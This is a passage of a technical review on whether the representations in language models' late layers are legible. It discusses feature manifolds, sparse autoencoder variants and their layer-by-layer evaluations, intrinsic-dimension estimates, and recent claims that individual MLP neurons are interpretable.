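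On a plain circle, however, neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. Fitting 150 counts into one turn limits $\delta$ to 2.4 degrees, at which two neighbouring counts would have a dot product of 0.999. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which moves neighbours further apart without making the vectors longer.

One such head is not enough, because its output is similar when 5 or 17 characters are left. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their sum separates all the values that matter. About 90% of the way through the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. When the researchers applied such a boundary to real text, it ranked a position that needed a line break above one that did not 91%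 of the time.

The account was also specific enough to suggest another test. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly from code.

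### The curve in a dictionary

Gurnee and colleagues first found the curve as separate dictionary entries that each covered part of it. Their dictionary was a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but has entries that can span several layers. Ten of its 10 million entries tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and their sum followed the curve closely, with slight kinks at the entries.

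This description is accurate, and each piece is easy to label. But it turns the rotation by an attention head into a table of interactions between ten count entries and a similar family for line width. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a "complexity tax". However, they found the curve through these pieces. They had first tried to find the mechanism by training readouts and swapping activations, but failed because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly.

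Individual entries can also be hard to recognise. The researchers saw dozens that were vaguely about line breaks, and could tell them apart only after testing them on artificial text. T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, reports similar hill-shaped entries and finds that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

Most of this curve is in the first layers, where the model in effect perceives its input. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied a later layer, 19 of 32, in Llama-3.1-8B. They found curves for temperature, colour, age and dates, and trained five types of SAE on the layer. Ideally, an SAE would cover a curve in three dimensions with about three entries that are always active together. But these SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant entries, so the reconstruction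 kept improving well past three entries. On the scale of years, some entries encoded the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years. A person who saw only one of these entries might not guess that it was part of a scale of years.

Bhalla and colleagues reassembled the pieces afterwards by grouping entries according to whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also revealed a curve that nobody had been looking for, which encodes how imprecise a scientific measurement is. They still call the approach a workaround, because entries that take part in several curves make the groups less distinct.

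### Regions and blocks

Other researchers have replaced the single direction as the basic unit. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activation space into regions and describe each activation by its region and its position within it:

$$x \approx \mu_r + W_r z$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the centre of region $r$, the columns of $W_r$ are ten directions specific to that region, and $z$ gives the position along them. One region in Llama covered film and book genres, and its directions separated fantasy from sitcoms and spy stories. *Through the LENS* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text.

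Shafran and colleagues studied layers about one third and two thirds of the way through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They rated 96% of the average decomposition as interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, against 29% for existing SAEs, but the two figures come from different tests. An SAE entry passed if its published description fitted the text, while a position within a region passed if annotators saw a theme in the nearest activations that was missing or much weaker in the farthest ones. A decomposition with two parts also has fewer chances to fail than one with dozens.

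Regions and SAEs are easier to compare on tests of causal effect. When the researchers tried to isolate the part of an activation that holds a city's continent, the regions scored 82% to 86% and SAEs about 71%. Pushing activations towards a region's centre usually produced text on the intended topic more reliably than amplifying an SAE entry did, but asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than either.

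The region method handles combinations of features poorly because it assumes that each activation comes from one region. A French text about cooking, for example, needs a region for French cooking. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structuring Sparsity*, using artificial activations that were sums of several known curves and surfaces. The region method recovered 38% of the variance of each component, while an ordinary SAE recovered 53%.

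Their own method, which recovered 93% to 97%, keeps the sum but replaces each single direction with a block of several. It selects a few blocks for each activation and lets the position inside each block vary freely. Recording which blocks are active also takes fewer bits than recording which single directions are. Specifying 30 active directions out of 3,000 takes 239 bits, while specifying 10 active three-direction blocks out of 1,000 takes 78. The positions and the remaining error take bits too, but in the image model DINOv3 the total was still lower than for SAEs, and it was lowest with blocks of two to four directions.

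Researchers had found many neurons in InceptionV1, an older image network, that each detect curved lines at one angle. A single block covered every angle. In DINOv3's final layer, the strength of one block tracked the brightness of a scene as the researchers moved an artificial sun around it. These are late-layer features that have several dimensions and can be described briefly, although brightness is a much simpler concept than a goal or a plan.

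### Products of features

Blocks still add up, so they do not solve the problem of conjunctions. The angle between two dictionary entries doesn't reveal a conjunction either. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that overlapping entries may never be active together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, instead add the interactions to the reconstruction:

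$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\, p_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} f_i f_j f_k\, q_{ijk}$$

The first two terms are the ordinary SAE. The vector $p_{ij}$ is what features $i$ and $j$ contribute jointly, and $q_{ijk}$ is what features $i$, $j$ and $k$ contribute jointly. Training sets the weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. The encoder does not change, so each strength $f_i$ still comes from a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

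In the three-neuron code, adding a product term of $(0, 0, -2k)$ exactly cancels the SAE's error when $a$ and $b$ are both true. The dictionary can then keep its entry for $a$ instead of replacing it with entries for "only $a$" and "both".

The 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own vector. PolySAE therefore gives each feature a short list of numbers, typically 64. For each pair, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and uses one shared matrix to convert the result into a direction. In GPT-2, this makes the SAE about 3% larger.

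The researchers tested it on GPT-2, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B, at layers from halfway to three quarters of the way through, with three rules for choosing the active entries. They measured how well a single entry could classify texts by, for example, language, profession or sentiment. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose by about 8 points. The gain was largest in GPT-2, at 11 to 12 points, and smallest in Gemma, at 1 to 5.

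PolySAE's reconstruction was no better than the ordinary SAE's. Its error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons and lower in three, and the differences were all small. If interactions between features made up much of what SAEs miss, the product terms should have reduced the error. The result fits Claflin's finding that products of features explain little of that error. PolySAE's benefit seems to be cleaner single features.

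Some of the products are easy to read. A feature for "star" and one for "coffee" have a strong joint term in a text about Starbucks, whereas the ordinary SAE had an entry for companies such as Apple and Google. The researchers had a language model score the readability of 70,000 pairs with a noticeable joint term, and only 12% (8,550 pairs) scored above 0.9 out of 1. The evidence that the model uses these combinations is also indirect. In the steering experiment, the researchers added $d_i + d_j$ to the activations, which tests the two individual directions but not the joint term.

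### The form of a description

Curves and conjunctions give some support to step 2 of the four-step argument, which says that no short sum of features can reproduce a mixed code. For both, a sum of single directions can be long or inaccurate. But "the number of characters since the last line break" is a short description of a curve in six dimensions, and it passes both tests of legibility because it predicts the activation and the effect of removing it. A description of a conjunction can be as short as "$a$, $b$, and a correction when both are true". Step 2 therefore limits only one form of description, but step 4 needs a limit on all of them.

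The sceptic can reply that someone has to find the right form, and each method searches only for the form its designers built in. Gurnee and colleagues could draw their curve because they could count characters and sort the activations by that count. They say this approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts without an obvious scale. For the parts of the task that depended on meaning, such as predicting the next word, they relied on ordinary dictionary entries. The curve for imprecise measurements is more encouraging, because Bhalla and colleagues found it without choosing a scale first.

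## What changes with depth, and how sparse autoencoders do there

Step 3 of the four-step argument is that late layers use high-dimensional mixed codes like those in prefrontal cortex. If so, dimensionality should stay high through the second half of a network, and sparse autoencoders should struggle there. Measurements of language models mostly go against the first prediction, and researchers have published surprisingly few numbers on the second.

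In a model with 32 layers, the late layers are the last 16, and the output layers are perhaps the last three or four. Many studies of large models cover only one layer, so it matters which one. According to *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic trained its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on the middle layer, while OpenAI trained its SAEs for GPT-4 on a layer about five sixths of the way through the model. The damage that an SAE with 16 million entries does to GPT-4's predictions is therefore evidence about a late layer.

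### Dimensionality from layer to layer

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated dimensionality at every layer of five language models, each with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and recorded the activation at the last token, the only position with information about the whole passage.

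They estimated the intrinsic dimension of these activations, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to say where one activation lies among its neighbours. The method relies on distances. If points lie evenly along a line, looking twice as far from one of them takes in twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface it takes in four times as many. So if $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, the dimension is about

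$$d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

The ratio $r_{2k}/r_k$ is 2 for a line, 1.41 for a surface and 1.035 for 20 dimensions. Cheng and colleagues used a statistical version of this idea and checked that their estimates were stable across neighbourhood sizes.

The estimates were in the tens, out of 4,096 available dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar peaks, of about 19 to 22, in six models whose streams had between 768 and 2,048 dimensions.

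In four of Cheng and colleagues' five models, dimensionality rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the high-dimensional phase lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The rise seems to come from processing language, because it largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the text's words, and it grew as a model trained. Models that reached this phase earlier tended to predict text better, with a correlation of 0.65 between the start of the phase and prediction error.

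The team trained small networks to read properties of a sentence from each layer. Sentence length became harder to read around the start of the high phase. It became easier to tell whether the sentence was grammatical, made sense or described two events in a plausible order. Accuracy on these three tasks was at or near its maximum during the high phase and stayed roughly constant through the later layers. Information about which words the sentence contained faded early and partly returned after the peak, probably because the model was preparing to output a word.

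Most late layers come after the peak in dimensionality, except in OPT. Dimensionality often rises again near the end, usually by less, but in OLMo the second rise was as high as the first. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mistral-7B, where estimated dimensionality grew from 25 at layer 25 to over 80 at layers 30 to 32. The layer that best separated correct from incorrect statements was layer 23, before this growth began, which suggests that the extra dimensions are used to choose a word. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found a similar pattern in Pythia-70M by estimating how many SAE features were effectively in use. The number grew in early layers, shrank in the middle and grew again before the end.

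*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activations are compressed about 40% to 60% of the way through the model, where tests of meaning give weak results and the form of the words has a strong influence. In most of Cheng and colleagues' models, by contrast, that stretch falls inside the high-dimensional phase, where tests of meaning gave good results. Both studies link better representation of meaning to a rise in dimensionality, but they place the rise at different depths.

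### What the estimates measure

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that these numbers cannot be true intrinsic dimensions. A layer can stretch the distance between two activations only by a limited factor, and no operation of that kind can raise the intrinsic dimension. Bending, folding or stretching a thread this way can't make it fill a sheet. The true dimension can therefore only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network measured.

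The problem is worse for language models because their vocabulary is finite. Texts therefore give separate points rather than a continuous surface, and a set of separate points has an intrinsic dimension of zero at every layer.

Schulte and Rügamer don't dispute the pattern, which appears in many independently trained models. They looked for its cause using 10,000 passages and three language models. In early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratio towards 1 and raised the estimate. The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly the variance of the activations is spread over linear directions. On this reading, activations spread over more directions in early layers and concentrate in fewer in later ones.

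That reading makes the pattern more relevant to step 3, because dimensionality in the argument means the number of independent directions that activity occupies. This number can differ from the intrinsic dimension. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count lies on a curve that has an intrinsic dimension of one but occupies six directions.

Even if the number of directions fell, a language model could still have a code like the one in monkeys' prefrontal cortex. With twenty directions, a linear readout can sort 21 conditions into two groups in every possible way, as long as the conditions lie in general position. In the digit-reading network of Bernardi and colleagues, for example, every grouping remained readable in a late layer. To compare a language model properly with the monkeys' neurons, researchers would have to choose a set of conditions and count the groupings a linear readout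 can make at each layer, because intrinsic dimension is a poor substitute for that count.

### The counterpart of prefrontal cortex

Late layers may not be the right ones to compare with prefrontal cortex. Some researchers match layers to brain areas by testing how well each layer's activations predict brain responses. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), predictions from two language models were best immediately after the last high-dimensional phase, but the brain responses concerned visual perception. There seems to be no equivalent study of prefrontal cortex, so any match between it and a band of layers is a guess.

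Rigotti and colleagues recorded their high-dimensional code while the monkeys held information in memory, before they could choose a response. The output layers of a language model look more like the stage where an animal prepares a movement. The high-dimensional phase is a better candidate for layers that hold a rich description of the situation before the model selects a response. In most of the models, this phase spans the middle of the network.

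The comparison is also loose because a brain area can sustain signals for seconds and receive feedback from later areas, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once for each token. Attention can pass information to later tokens at every depth. "Late" therefore refers to a position within a single pass, and a plan may last much longer than one pass.

If the middle layers are the fair counterpart to a frontal area of the brain, the doubt about whether people can understand the features applies to them at least as much as to the late layers. An SAE's success on a feature that promotes one word just before the output would then be little evidence of how well SAEs work in the middle layers.

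### From describing the input to promoting the output

Late features also differ from early ones in what they do. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 SAE features from each layer of two Google language models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, to find the 20 tokens the feature would promote most if it acted on the output directly.

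They then gave each feature two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that appear on its list of 20.
- The output score measures how much likelier the leading token on the list becomes when the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

One feature at layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81, but none of the tokens that activated it most were on its list.

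In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. Few features scored high on both. A description of a late feature based on the texts that activate it will therefore often miss what the feature does. This is a more specific form of the problem that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

Between those two stretches, from about half to two thirds of the way through, both scores were low. The scores only detect features tied to particular tokens, so low scores don't show that the features there lack a clear meaning. A feature for sarcasm might respond to thousands of different words and change the tone of the reply without favouring any one word. It would score close to zero on both measures even if a short description predicted its activity and its effects. The low scores show that token lists don't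 work in this part of the network, so other kinds of description have to be tested there.

### SAE scores by layer

Researchers usually score an SAE by its reconstruction error or by how much the model's loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

The first kind of score is easy to misread, because teams define it differently. He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose the average activation has three times the squared length of the typical variation around it. An SAE that misses 20% of the variation then scores 80% by *Gemma Scope*'s definition and 95% by He and colleagues'. Since the average can change from layer to layer,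 He and colleagues' definition can also make one layer look easier than another when the SAE captures the same share of the variation in both.

He and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, numbering the layers from 0. At layer 15, an SAE with 128,000 entries, about 50 of them active at a time, increased the loss by 0.162, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 15% less probability. In the version of the model trained to follow instructions, the same SAE increased the loss by 0.090, or about 9% less probability. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the SAE fits the instruction-following model better, since that model's predictions on chat text may be harder to disturb.

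The SAEs transferred to the instruction-trained model without significant degradation at every layer except the last, just before the output. He et al. do not explain this exception, but it suggests that evidence from the output layers should be considered separately from evidence about the other late layers.

Gemma Scope includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Lieberum and colleagues describe their performance as varying smoothly through both models, with no sign that they suddenly stop working at some depth. They also found that errors in the residual stream did more damage than errors in the output of a single attention or MLP step, because every later layer takes the stream as input.

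Loss is hard to compare between layers because an error at layer 5 passes through 20 more layers than an error at layer 25, and those layers can correct it or make it worse. A small increase in loss at a late layer might mean that the SAE found the right features, or that few layers remained for the error to affect.

There is less evidence on whether late layers need bigger dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with about a million entries at only three depths in each of the two models, the latest about three quarters of the way through. They ran their systematic comparison of dictionary sizes on a middle layer. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which studies how well a linear formula predicts SAE errors, used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of the 9B model for its main analysis of dictionary size, because Lieberum and colleagues had trained the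 most SAEs on those layers.

Scores for feature descriptions are even rarer. He et al. picked 768 features at random from layers 7, 15 and 23 and from two types of SAE. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read the 20 passages that activated each feature most, described the feature and rated how consistent the pattern was. The researchers checked some features by hand and found no pattern in about 10%. This is encouraging, but the figure combines the three layers and doesn't cover the last quarter of the network. It also leaves out passages that activated a feature weakly, where a description is most likely to fail.

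Lieberum and colleagues report human ratings of features from layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The ratings differed little between three types of SAE. Because the study compared types of SAE rather than layers, it doesn't show whether features get harder to describe later in the network.

### Deleting features that stand for one token

The most thorough test of what features do at each depth is *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 3.9 million SAE features in six language models. It looked for features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". The correct label for such a feature is obvious, so nobody has to judge whether a description is good enough.

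For the deletion experiments, the researchers chose features whose direction in the residual stream closely matched the starting vector of one token and matched those of other tokens much less. This left at most a few hundred features per layer, and sometimes only a handful. They subtracted each feature from the activation wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for the matching token. For comparison, they deleted other features from the same SAE that were about equally active.

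They did this at every available layer for seven combinations of model and SAE, which makes 208 layers in all. In 178 of them, deleting single-token features lowered the score of their token significantly more than deleting the comparison features did. The effect grew with depth, as the results for two of the models show:

| Model and type of SAE | Layers with a significant effect | Average change in score, first quarter of layers | Average change in score, last quarter of layers |
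|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.020 | −0.262 |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.006 | −0.182 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.010 | −0.043 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.070 | −0.229 |

BatchTopK, another SAE design, limits the average number of active entries. A change of −0.262 lowers the token's odds against any other token by about 23%, while a change of −0.020 lowers them by 2%. Late deletions did 13 to 30 times as much damage as early ones in Gemma 2 2B, but only three to four times as much in Gemma 3 1B.

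Early deletions, by contrast, disturbed what the researchers could read from the layers that followed, and the total disturbance was 4 to 16 times as large as for late deletions. Much of this gap may arise because early deletions have more layers after them to disturb. In a model with 26 layers, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it on average, and one in the last quarter has about three. If every deletion did the same damage to each later layer, the gap would be roughly this size.

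The growth with depth is also partly expected, since a feature that points towards a token affects that token's score more directly when few layers remain. To check that their selection method did not create the whole effect, Cho and colleagues compared the features with others that matched token vectors equally well. The difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

A significant effect here can still be small. Across all six models, deleting a feature for an ordinary noun changed the noun's score by 0.063 on average, and only 13% of these deletions changed it by more than 0.1. Deleting features for numbers had a much larger effect, with an average drop of 0.522.

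Single-token features remain legible in late layers. Removing a late feature labelled with a word usually has the effect the label suggests, and the effect is stronger than for an early feature. But single-token features are about as far as a feature can get from a goal or a plan, so someone can accept every number in the table and still be sceptical about abstract features. In GPT-2, 91% of single-token features were in the first layer, and in the Gemma 2 models they made up less than half a percent of a layer's features by one measure.

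The results also depended on the SAE. After deleting a feature, Cho and colleagues checked whether the token kept roughly its old rank in a readout from the same layer. It did for 96% to 98% of features with the Llama Scope SAEs, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With the Gemma 2 SAEs, it did for 62% to 71%. The two sets of SAEs were trained on different language models, which could explain some of the gap. But the team also found differences between two types of SAE on the same models, after matching 627 tokens, so a feature's importance depends partly on the SAE it comes from.

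### SAEs trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it should score low on a good test of understanding. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used only the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the feature was active.

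The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially in the larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, they overlapped throughout the network. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so the test did measure something, but it didn't detect whether the network had learned anything.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text itself. Most words and topics are absent from any given passage, so language is already sparse, and a random network may preserve much of that sparsity. An SAE can find a feature for "triangle" because the word has its own starting vector, even if the network computes nothing about triangles.

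They did find that trained and random networks differed in how many tokens each feature responded to. Features became less tied to particular tokens with depth in trained networks, but stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer in random ones. The number of tokens is only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is, since a meaningless feature could also respond to many tokens.

In late layers, a high description score is weak evidence that the SAE has found a step in the network's computation, because an SAE on a random network can get a similar score. But late features in trained networks should be harder to describe than features for single words, and their scores were not clearly worse. Anyone who expects late features to be impossible to describe has to explain that result. A stricter test, which also required descriptions to predict weak activity and the effects of deletion, might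 distinguish SAEs that have found a step in the computation from those that have not.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAEs with random baselines. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues examine whether SAEs beat such baselines.

### Different dictionaries for the same layer

Cho and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If an SAE discovered the network's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Cho and colleagues also cite Leask and colleagues, who concluded that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning the one correct set of parts that every analysis should find.

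Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its units. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a feature in the larger SAE that was active only on texts about Brexit. The closest match in the smaller SAEs was a general feature for historical movements. They take this as a sign that larger dictionaries find features that smaller ones miss. But Lieberum and colleagues raise the possibility that the pressure towards sparsity may make a large dictionary use entries for common combinations of features it already has, like the entry for "both" in the three-neuron code.

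Disagreement between dictionaries is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of what a layer represents. It is less serious for legibility, because two dictionaries can divide a layer into different features and both predict what the network will do. It becomes a problem for legibility when an explanation holds in one dictionary and fails in the other, as happened in some of the deletion results.

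### Steering and other practical uses

SAEs have disappointed some of their developers on practical tasks, which are a tougher test than description scores. After negative results on such tasks in 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from basic research on SAEs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions this change but also introduces a new set of SAEs, so the team evidently still sees a use for them. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the release covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and should help researchers trace computations that span several layers.

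Critics and defenders of SAEs have used the same test of steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its text towards a chosen concept. On the AxBench benchmark, SAE features scored 0.191 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.140 at layer 31, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

Arad and colleagues reply that the benchmark chose features by what activates them, which is the wrong criterion for steering. When they kept only features with high output scores, the results rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. SAEs then competed with some methods that learn from labelled examples, although prompting still scored about twice as high. Selection accounts for only part of the rise, because their own runs without it already scored 0.293 and 0.387. It helped less at layer 31, probably because most features that late in the network promote particular outputs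 anyway.

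## Whether single neurons in late layers are legible

Some of the problems with SAEs disappear if researchers use a network's own MLP neurons as the units of explanation. Two teams that study the same model then study the same units. There is also no error term, because an MLP layer's contribution to the residual stream is exactly the sum of what its neurons write. Researchers mostly gave up on neurons because so many looked polysemantic, especially in late layers. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up too early.

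### The last layer of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, was the main test case for early interpretability research. Researchers who examined its last layer found almost no neurons they could easily interpret. In October 2026, one of those researchers, Nick Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that flaws in the architecture had overloaded the late layers and that weak tools had made them look even less coherent than they were. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

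This is hard to reconcile with superposition. The retrained network had no extra neurons and learned from the same images, so any shortage of neurons should have remained.

Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the cause, each neuron in the smaller networks should instead have represented more unrelated things.

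These results depend on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and he calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. But he has put the retrained network's neurons online, so other people can check them.

He also reinterprets two famous examples from the original network. One is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. The other is a circuit that he and his colleague Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination and that he knows of no other published circuit of this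 kind.

In his account, most neurons that seem polysemantic started by detecting one thing and came to detect related things as well. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, and they too were coming to detect related things.

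There is some contrary evidence, but it comes from InceptionV1's early layers. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found curve detectors missing from the known set of neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. The neurons were evidently not a complete list of features. However, the extra curve detectors are weak evidence of superposition, because the sparsity penalty favours extra SAE features around the circle of curve orientations whether or not the network uses them. The split neurons are harder for Cammarata to explain.

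### How many jobs a neuron has

The neurons in most current language models are more complicated than the ReLU neurons in the original transformer. Each takes two weighted sums of the stream and multiplies them after passing one through a nonlinear function:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The neuron then adds $a(x)\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is its fixed output vector. $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, so the sum $g \cdot x$ acts as a gate. Suppose $u \cdot x$ is 2. If $g \cdot x$ is 4, the gate is open and the activation is 7.9. If $g \cdot x$ is −4, the gate is almost closed and the activation is −0.1. If $g \cdot x$ is 4 but $u \cdot x$ is −2, the activation is −7.9, so the neuron pushes the stream in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls the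 two signs the neuron's poles and judges them separately, because they can have different meanings.

From preliminary audits of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

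Earlier studies were much less encouraging. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer transformer, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated study that Cammarata began at OpenAI, also in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the improvement since then to better tools and newer models. But the criteria also changed, so the three figures aren't directly comparable.

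Cammarata says the precise figure depends on what counts as one thing and how weak a response the judge considers. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Each neuron could be counted as doing one job or several. The tool can also make a neuron look less legible than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's activity seemed unrelated because the tool examined only the preceding text, but the next word was "boat".

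Under the definition used here, a neuron doesn't need a single function to be legible. The description "The Titanic, and more weakly other voyages and steam engines" is short enough to read and could pass both tests. But an audit of whether a neuron's inputs are related doesn't measure whether a description is predictive, because someone can find a theme in the examples and still be unable to say which new text will activate the neuron.

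The 90% figure is for the whole model, and Cammarata says the share varies with depth, but it still limits how illegible the late layers can be. If the audits sampled all layers evenly and every pole without one main job were in the second half of the network, 80% of the poles there would still have one, and at most 8% would be unexplained. But a narrow band of layers could do much worse. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and 4% of its neurons would fill about two and a half of them.

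### Descriptions that predict strong activations

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions more strictly on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The chosen experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

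If the loss had been 2.0, for example, it would have risen by 0.058, so the model would typically have given the correct next token about 6% less probability. Replacing the activation at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B with an SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162. This comparison favours neurons, but it is uneven because the SAE replaced everything in the stream at that layer, whereas Tigges and colleagues left the stream's other contents and the attention steps intact.

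A small average increase in loss can also include serious damage to a few tokens. If the whole increase of 0.058 fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would rise by 5.8, and its probability would fall by a factor of about 330. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether weak activations matter most in unusual situations, which contribute little to an average.

To find out what neurons do, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each one and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. This method groups a neuron's activity by how the network produces and uses it, so it doesn't require deciding whether two texts are about the same thing.

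AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Prediction.** A language model that read only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron, when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. With the neuron switched off and its strong activations replaced by these estimates, the network recovered 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore.
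- **Written inputs.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The prediction test is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both on passages where the neuron is strongly active and on those where it isn't. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 and correctly flag about one. Random text also rarely contains near misses, such as a passage about Utah for a neuron that responds to Colorado. The simulation test is harder, because the estimates have to be accurate at the tokens where the neuron affects the output. But it still tests only whether a description predicts the neuron's activity, not whether a reader could say what removing the neuron would change.

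Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions become more precise as activations get stronger. The activations that matter most are therefore also the easiest to describe, but the remaining 94% or so of each neuron's activations lack an equally good description. The researchers also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

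### What a neuron writes

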